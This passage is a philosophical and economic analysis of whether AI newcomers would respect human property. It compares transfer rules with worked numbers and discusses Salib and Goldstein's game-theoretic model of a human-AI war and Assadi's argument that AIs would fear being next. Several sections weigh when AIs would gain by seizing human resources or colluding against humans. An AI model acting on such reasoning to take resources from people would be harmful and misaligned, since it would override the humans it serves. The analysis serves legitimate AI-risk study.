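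In his argument, post-persons would treat humans exactly as morality allowed, so humans would have no grounds to complain about the sacrifices themselves. But humans could complain about the earlier decision to create beings whose needs would take priority over theirs. Nobody has a duty to create post-persons, and if people don't create them, those needs will not arise.

Agar's argument depends on different levels of moral status, which Harsanyi's theory does not need. *The perils of post persons*, a reply to Agar, points out that if status depends on interests, a being with stronger interests gets a higher status almost automatically. So for a utilitarian, super-beneficiaries could threaten human owners in much the same way as post-persons could.

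Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, gives two replies. The first is that post-persons might have to compensate humans for any harm. Partly because of what humans have done to monkeys, Agar infers that post-persons would leave humans worse off. But humans often treat monkeys wrongly, and Agar assumes that post-persons would always behave well. The second reply is that the value of the new lives could outweigh the harm. Douglas imagines a godlike observer who could add people to a world of animals, though this would make the animals' lives worse. It is far from obvious that this would be wrong.

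Douglas's first reply fits Shulman and Bostrom's compromise well. If digital minds made the economy a million times as large, humans with 0.01 percent of it would be 100 times richer than they are now. Few owners could then complain that someone had created the digital minds, as long as the human share was secure and reached those owners. If nobody can secure that share, Agar's objection remains strong, because humans would have given up the one decision that was fully under their control.

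His argument also suggests that if present owners do lose out, the makers of the digital minds should compensate them. The minds did not choose to exist, but their makers could have foreseen that the minds would have a strong claim to other people's land. A government could require makers to cover the owners' losses as well as each mind's running costs. Makers would then have a reason to create a digital mind only if someone valued its existence enough to pay for both.

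## Newcomers who own property and expect successors: three rules compared in numbers

A digital mind that buys a field is both a newcomer and an owner. It gains from a law that moves land to whoever benefits most from it, until engineers build a successor that would benefit even more. Newcomers who foresee this have their own reasons to want secure property, and a law that secured their property might also protect the humans who owned land before them.

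The rules to compare are permanent protection, immediate transfer to whoever would gain most, and an announced phase-out.

### What the owners' expectations are worth

These figures are illustrative and assume that utility rises in proportion to resources. Owners hold resources that yield 100 units a year. Each unit is worth 1 to them and k to newcomers. If the government takes the resources without warning, the owners' disappointment causes a one-time loss of utility, D, of 1,000, which equals everything they get from their holdings in ten years.

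A phase-out of N years avoids this cost if the owners have enough time to change their plans. But newcomers go without in the meantime, which lowers total utility by 100(k − 1) a year. Waiting is therefore better than an immediate transfer only if

N < D/(100(k − 1)).

The longest wait worth accepting is 10 years if k is 2, one year if k is 11, and less than four days if k is 1,001. The table gives total utility over 50 years, with a five-year phase-out.

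| Rule | k = 2 | k = 11 | k = 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent protection | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Immediate transfer | 9,000 | 54,000 | 5,004,000 |
| Phase-out after 5 years | 9,500 | 50,000 | 4,505,000 |

Five years may not be enough notice. If the owners will live another 40 years and the government waits until they die, as Bentham advised, the delay is worthwhile only if k is below 1.25. If k is 11, D would have to exceed 40,000 to justify the delay, or 400 years' worth of what the owners get from their holdings.

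A shorter warning might avoid part of the disappointment. Suppose each year of notice halves D. The first year then saves 500 units, the second 250 and the third 125. If k is 2, each year of waiting loses 100 units, so three years is best. If k is 11, each year loses 1,000 units, so even the first year loses more than it saves.

Once the present owners are gone, nobody has reason to count on the holdings, so D is zero. Keeping the holdings where they are would then mean a loss of 100(k − 1) every year without sparing anyone disappointment. The owners' expectations can therefore justify a delay, which gets shorter as k rises, but not permanent protection.

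### When newcomers also have something to lose

Now suppose newcomers own everything that humans don't. Let R be the total resources and h the share that humans hold. Under permanent protection, total utility is

R(h + k(1 − h)).

Suppose a public rule instead gives every holding to its best user. At present this means the newcomers, who would have a utility of kR if nothing else changed. But they know that under the same rule they will lose everything when more capable successors arrive. They invest less, spend more on guarding and hiding what they have, and worry. If this destroys a fraction f of all welfare, total utility is

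(1 − f)kR.

Protection is better if h + k(1 − h) is greater than k(1 − f). Subtracting k from both sides and dividing by k gives

f > h(1 − 1/k).

Let k be 1,000. If humans hold 0.01 percent of resources, the share in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, protection is better when insecurity would destroy more than about 0.01 percent of welfare. If humans hold 50 percent of resources, insecurity would have to destroy more than 49.95 percent of it.

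Giving the newcomers a greater capacity for welfare makes very little difference to this result. Suppose there are 1 million units of resources and humans hold 100 of them. If k is 1,000, giving those 100 units to the newcomers adds 99,900 units of utility. The newcomers would then own everything and have 1 billion units of utility, so losing 0.01 percent of it to insecurity, or 100,000 units, cancels the gain. If k is 1 million, the gain rises to about 100 million, but 0.01 percent of the newcomers' welfare is also 100 million.

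Insecurity wastes resources that newcomers would have used, so the harm it does rises with their capacity. f never has to be greater than h, however large k becomes. But D stays at 1,000 no matter how much the newcomers could gain, because it measures the suffering of human owners.

Even a slight effect on investment could protect a small human share. If insecurity reduced economic growth from 5 percent a year to 4.999 percent, output would be 0.01 percent lower after about 11 years.

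A much larger loss is possible if everyone's property becomes insecure. In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (AXRP, 2026), Assadi says that after the Bolsheviks took almost all of Russia's land and factories, industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the damage the seizures caused. A rule that moved property only when a much better user arrived would probably do far less harm.

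Humans may be in the most danger when they still own half of everything but no longer do useful work. While they still work, their own insecurity would reduce output and so increase f. Later, they may own so little that taking it is hardly worth the effort.

### One law for humans and robots

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to offer, so they mainly need their new neighbours to respect their property. Hanson thinks humans could live comfortably on their "retirement income" if robots applied the same law to humans as to each other. He considers shared law more important than shared values.

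A reply, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, objects that robots who wanted humans to be happy would be much better than robots who merely traded with them. This is true, but it doesn't help if nobody knows how to build robots who want this, or if later robots come to want something else.

Another reply, *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, considers when a powerful AI would gain by robbing humans. At first glance, it would gain if the property were worth more than the cost of stealing it plus whatever the humans would have produced with it. The inequality above also includes the cost to everyone else who owns property, which a single thief might ignore.

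### Peace through trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems that can pursue long-term goals the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They use a game-theory model to explain why these rights might help prevent a war between humans and AIs.

In the game, humans and AIs get 3,000 each if they leave each other alone and 1,000 each if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Contracts let the two sides trade instead, and each exchange gives both sides 3. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it could have gained by attacking.

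Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally require more exchanges. But if each exchange has a chance q of being the last, the expected gain from trade is 3/q, which is more than 5,000 only if q is below 0.06 percent. If q is higher, no number of planned exchanges would be enough.

Even when trade is worth more than an attack, each side will attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein draw on work by Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten on how people choose between two stable outcomes. If the other side is equally likely to attack or trade, attacking gives 3,000 on average. Trading does better only if peaceful trade is worth more than 6,000, which takes more than 2,000 exchanges. Salib and Goldstein expect the real gains from trade to be far larger.

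They put much less trust in promises that only transfer something from one side to the other. If humans promise never to delete an AI, they give up whatever they could gain by deleting it, so the AI has reason to doubt the promise. Newcomers who promised to leave humans 0.01 percent of all resources would have a similar reason to break their promise, unless humans had something to offer in return.

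Humans could sell their land and minerals, but only until the buyers who valued them most owned them. After that, humans would have to sell their work. Salib and Goldstein think they might be able to do so even if AIs were better at every job. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, losing $500 in earnings. She is better off paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long.

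An AI with too few computer chips might similarly hire humans to look after its machines, to free its chips for other work. But an AI with too little energy would have no such reason, because humans need energy to stay alive. Salib and Goldstein accept that if human work became worthless to AIs, these rights would no longer protect humans.

The destruction caused by a war might still deter an attack. Suppose AIs were certain to win a war that destroyed a share c of all resources. They would end up with 1 − c, compared with 1 − h if they left humans alone, so attacking would leave them better off only if c was less than h. If humans held 0.01 percent, very little destruction would deter the AIs. But Salib and Goldstein point out that an extremely powerful AI might be able to win with almost no losses.

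### The fear of being next

Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that AIs might respect human property even if humans did no useful work. His example is Alaska, whose property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 American states could amend the Constitution, take all of that property and win any war that followed. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that people elsewhere would realise they might be next.

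Daniel Filan, who interviews Assadi for AXRP, objects that Alaskans do useful work. He says AIs could take property only from those who produce nothing, so any AI with a job would feel safe. Assadi replies that AIs with jobs will probably become obsolete too. By then they may have savings, and they won't want a rule that lets others take property from anyone who has stopped working. He adds more tentatively that some AIs might want to retire.

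Filan then imagines AIs that will never become obsolete and do 60 percent of the work, while weaker AIs do the other 40 percent. Assadi thinks the weaker AIs might strike or demand higher wages if the stronger ones robbed humans. If fear led the weaker AIs to do 0.1 percent less work, total output could fall by 0.04 percent, four times what the stronger AIs would gain from taking a human share of 0.01 percent.

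The stronger AIs could also rob the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the stolen computers. Assadi replies that the weaker AIs might destroy their own computers first. He also thinks small, cheap AIs may always be best for simple jobs, so the stronger AIs would have to replace the ones they had destroyed.

Filan's comparison with animals is harder to answer. Humans kill pigs for food and don't spare them in the hope that future AIs will follow their example. Assadi says most people have never considered how AIs might treat them, whereas AIs will know from the start that successors are coming. But Filan points out that most people who work on the risks of AI have considered this, and most of them still eat meat.

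This is a reason to doubt that newcomers would protect humans just to set a good example. Owning property under the same legal system as humans gives them a more practical reason. Pigs have never owned land under human law, so killing them doesn't make anyone's title to land less secure. But if a court cancelled a human's title to a field, a digital mind with the same kind of title to the next field might reasonably doubt that its own was secure.

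Assadi's argument requires AIs to own property, but companies might not spend money training AIs that could keep their own wages. Assadi suggests that companies could train AIs to hand over much of their pay, or that companies could keep a share of what the AIs earned. Filan replies that anyone who can make an AI hand over its wages can probably make it respect human property too. Assadi thinks this might work for the first AIs, but he expects the goals of later ones to drift. Property law would then protect humans from AIs that no longer cared about them.

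Other safety measures could also weaken the fear of successors. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight, partly because a sudden increase in their power could make peace less attractive to them. If such limits worked perfectly, existing AIs would have fewer successors to fear and less reason to worry about a rule of robbing the obsolete. This weakens Assadi's case, but not Salib and Goldstein's, which relies on trade.

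### Taking property from humans only

Newcomers could try to avoid all insecurity by taking everything from humans while guaranteeing everyone else's property. If they believed the guarantee, f would be close to zero and the inequality would favour taking humans' property.

Humans and digital minds are easy to tell apart, so newcomers might be calm about a law that applied only to humans, just as a mill owner could be calm about the law that freed the slaves.

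There is some historical evidence for both sides. Assadi argues that when the American government broke its treaties with the Cherokees and took their land, other tribes became less willing to trust its offers, which made later wars worse. This cost was real, but it came from the people with most reason to think they would be next, while white farmers could go on trusting their own titles. Assadi accepts that the British colonists who seized Tasmania may have gained from taking everything, since the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. He thinks such seizures are more likely when two societies meet suddenly than when they have grown up under the same law.

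He also mentions Martin Niemöller, a German pastor who at first supported Hitler and had no objection to discrimination against Jews. Niemöller turned against the regime when its persecution went further than he had expected and reached Christians of Jewish descent, including members of his own congregation.

Suppose newcomers would lose half their welfare to insecurity if they were certain that the exception would one day include them, and that the loss is proportional to how likely they think this is. If humans hold 0.01 percent of resources, protecting their property is better as long as newcomers see more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of being next. If humans hold 50 percent, newcomers would have to be almost certain of it.

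The reason for the exception might well create this much doubt. If newcomers take human property because they would gain more from it, their successors will have the same reason to take the newcomers' property. A rule that allowed only human property to be taken might produce more utility today, but the next generation could improve it in the same way by extending it to the property of the first digital minds, and existing minds could foresee this.

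Newcomers could choose a more principled rule that allows a transfer only if the new user would gain at least 100 times as much as the owner. Humans would lose their property to minds that gained 1,000 times as much, but those minds would have to fear only successors that gained at least 100 times as much as they did. Filan suggests on AXRP that progress might eventually stop because nobody could get any more out of each atom. If newcomers knew they were near that limit, the rule would protect them and leave humans with no defence. If they only hoped they were near it, a 1 in 5,000 chance of being wrong would be enough to protect a human share of 0.01 percent.

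Assadi replies in his essay that "AIs versus humans" might not be the natural division. Organisations may contain both AIs and humans, and different kinds of AI may have less in common with each other than with some humans. He warns that denying rights to all AIs could give them a common cause against humans.

The argument depends on there being many newcomers who can't act as one. A single AI that quickly became more powerful than everyone else would have no peers to alarm by taking human property. Assadi's personal estimate of the chance of an explosion in AI software is 5 to 10 percent. The argument would also fail if many AIs co-operated perfectly, because they could agree to rob humans and never rob each other. He doubts that AIs will manage this, since they may have reasons to hide what they know and may be unable to commit their future selves to an agreement.

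### Newcomers who don't fear loss

Engineers could build newcomers that never worried about losing their property. This would remove the distress from f, but not necessarily the loss of investment. Assadi discusses an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Even if such an AI felt nothing about its factory, it could see that it shouldn't build one that someone else would soon take.

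The investment would continue if the AI wanted its successors to have the factory. An AI that expected the next owner to make more paperclips would welcome the transfer. Digital minds that cared equally about everyone's welfare would also keep working and saving, because whoever received their property would gain more from it. In both cases f could be close to zero. The newcomers' own security would then be no reason to protect human property.

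Shulman and Bostrom's proposal to design minds that want humans to keep their holdings would avoid this problem by relying on the minds' preferences rather than their fear. Designers who wanted to rely on fear would have to build newcomers that care about keeping their own property and expect successors with different goals. It would be strange to build anxious minds just to protect human landowners, and their anxiety would count against the plan.

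Newcomers might instead trust a promise that the taking would happen only once. But as with any levy for newcomers, the reason for it would apply again whenever engineers made a better mind. A binding constitution might make the promise more believable, but it could protect humans just as easily, and newcomers would have to explain why they had left humans out.

### Counting the successors' welfare

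A newcomer who wants to keep its property can ignore what its successors would gain, but Harsanyi's impartial observer has to count those gains because the observer is as likely to be any one of the successors as to be the newcomer.

Suppose newcomers own everything and successors would get ten times as much welfare from each unit as they do. The newcomers are now the existing owners, so h is 100 percent and k is 10. By the same inequality, protecting them is best only if insecurity would destroy more than 90 percent of welfare. Newcomers may therefore support secure property for their own sake even when it lowers total utility.

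The earlier calculation with f left out any gain from passing property to successors. If that gain is large, f must be the loss from insecurity minus the gain, which could be negative. If f is negative, the transfer rule is better than protection, despite the newcomers' fear.

Economic growth can reduce this difficulty. Suppose existing owners keep a fixed amount of property while total resources double every year. After 14 years, their holdings are about 0.006 percent of the total. Successors could earn and own the rest, so protecting the old holdings would deprive them of very little. But if resources were fixed, or if humans owned the land and its value rose as fast as everything else, permanent protection could keep most resources away from the minds that would gain most from them.

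Successors could try to buy the old holdings, but a mind that would get enormous pleasure from a field may have nothing to offer the field's owner.

### A phase-out that applies to everyone

A phase-out could give newcomers most of the security they want without protecting anyone's property forever. For example, everyone, human or digital, could keep a holding for 30 years, after which it would go to whoever would gain most from it.

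How much this deters investors depends on the rate of return. At 5 percent a year, about 23 percent of the value of a permanent income comes from the years after the first 30. At 50 percent a year, which might be possible in a very fast-growing economy, those later years account for about 0.0005 percent. Investors would then have almost as much reason to buy the property as if they could keep it forever.

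Some loss would remain, because owners near the end of their 30 years would have little reason to repair what they were about to lose. If one holding in 30 was in its last year, and its output fell by 1 percent as a result, total output would fall by about 0.03 percent. That is still about three times as large as a human share of 0.01 percent.

The table compares the three rules, assuming k is 1,000, insecurity destroys 30 percent of welfare under immediate transfer, and the phase-out loses 1 percent. Each figure is yearly welfare as a percentage of what newcomers would have if they owned everything and felt completely secure.

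| Rule | Humans hold 0.01 percent | Humans hold 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent protection | 99.99 | 50 |
| Immediate transfer | 70 | 70 |
| Phase-out, after the first 30 years | 99 | 99 |

Permanent protection is best if humans hold 0.01 percent of the resources, while the phase-out is best in the long run if they hold half, though newcomers have to wait for it. The phase-out overtakes immediate transfer after about 51 years, counting the first 30 years, when humans still have half the resources. These results exclude any further gain from passing property to later successors, which would favour the two transfer rules.

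Thirty years would also mean something different to each owner. A digital mind that ran 1,000 times as fast as a human would have 30,000 subjective years to use its field, and few of its plans would reach that far. A woman of 50 could keep her farm until she was 80, but she couldn't promise it to her children.
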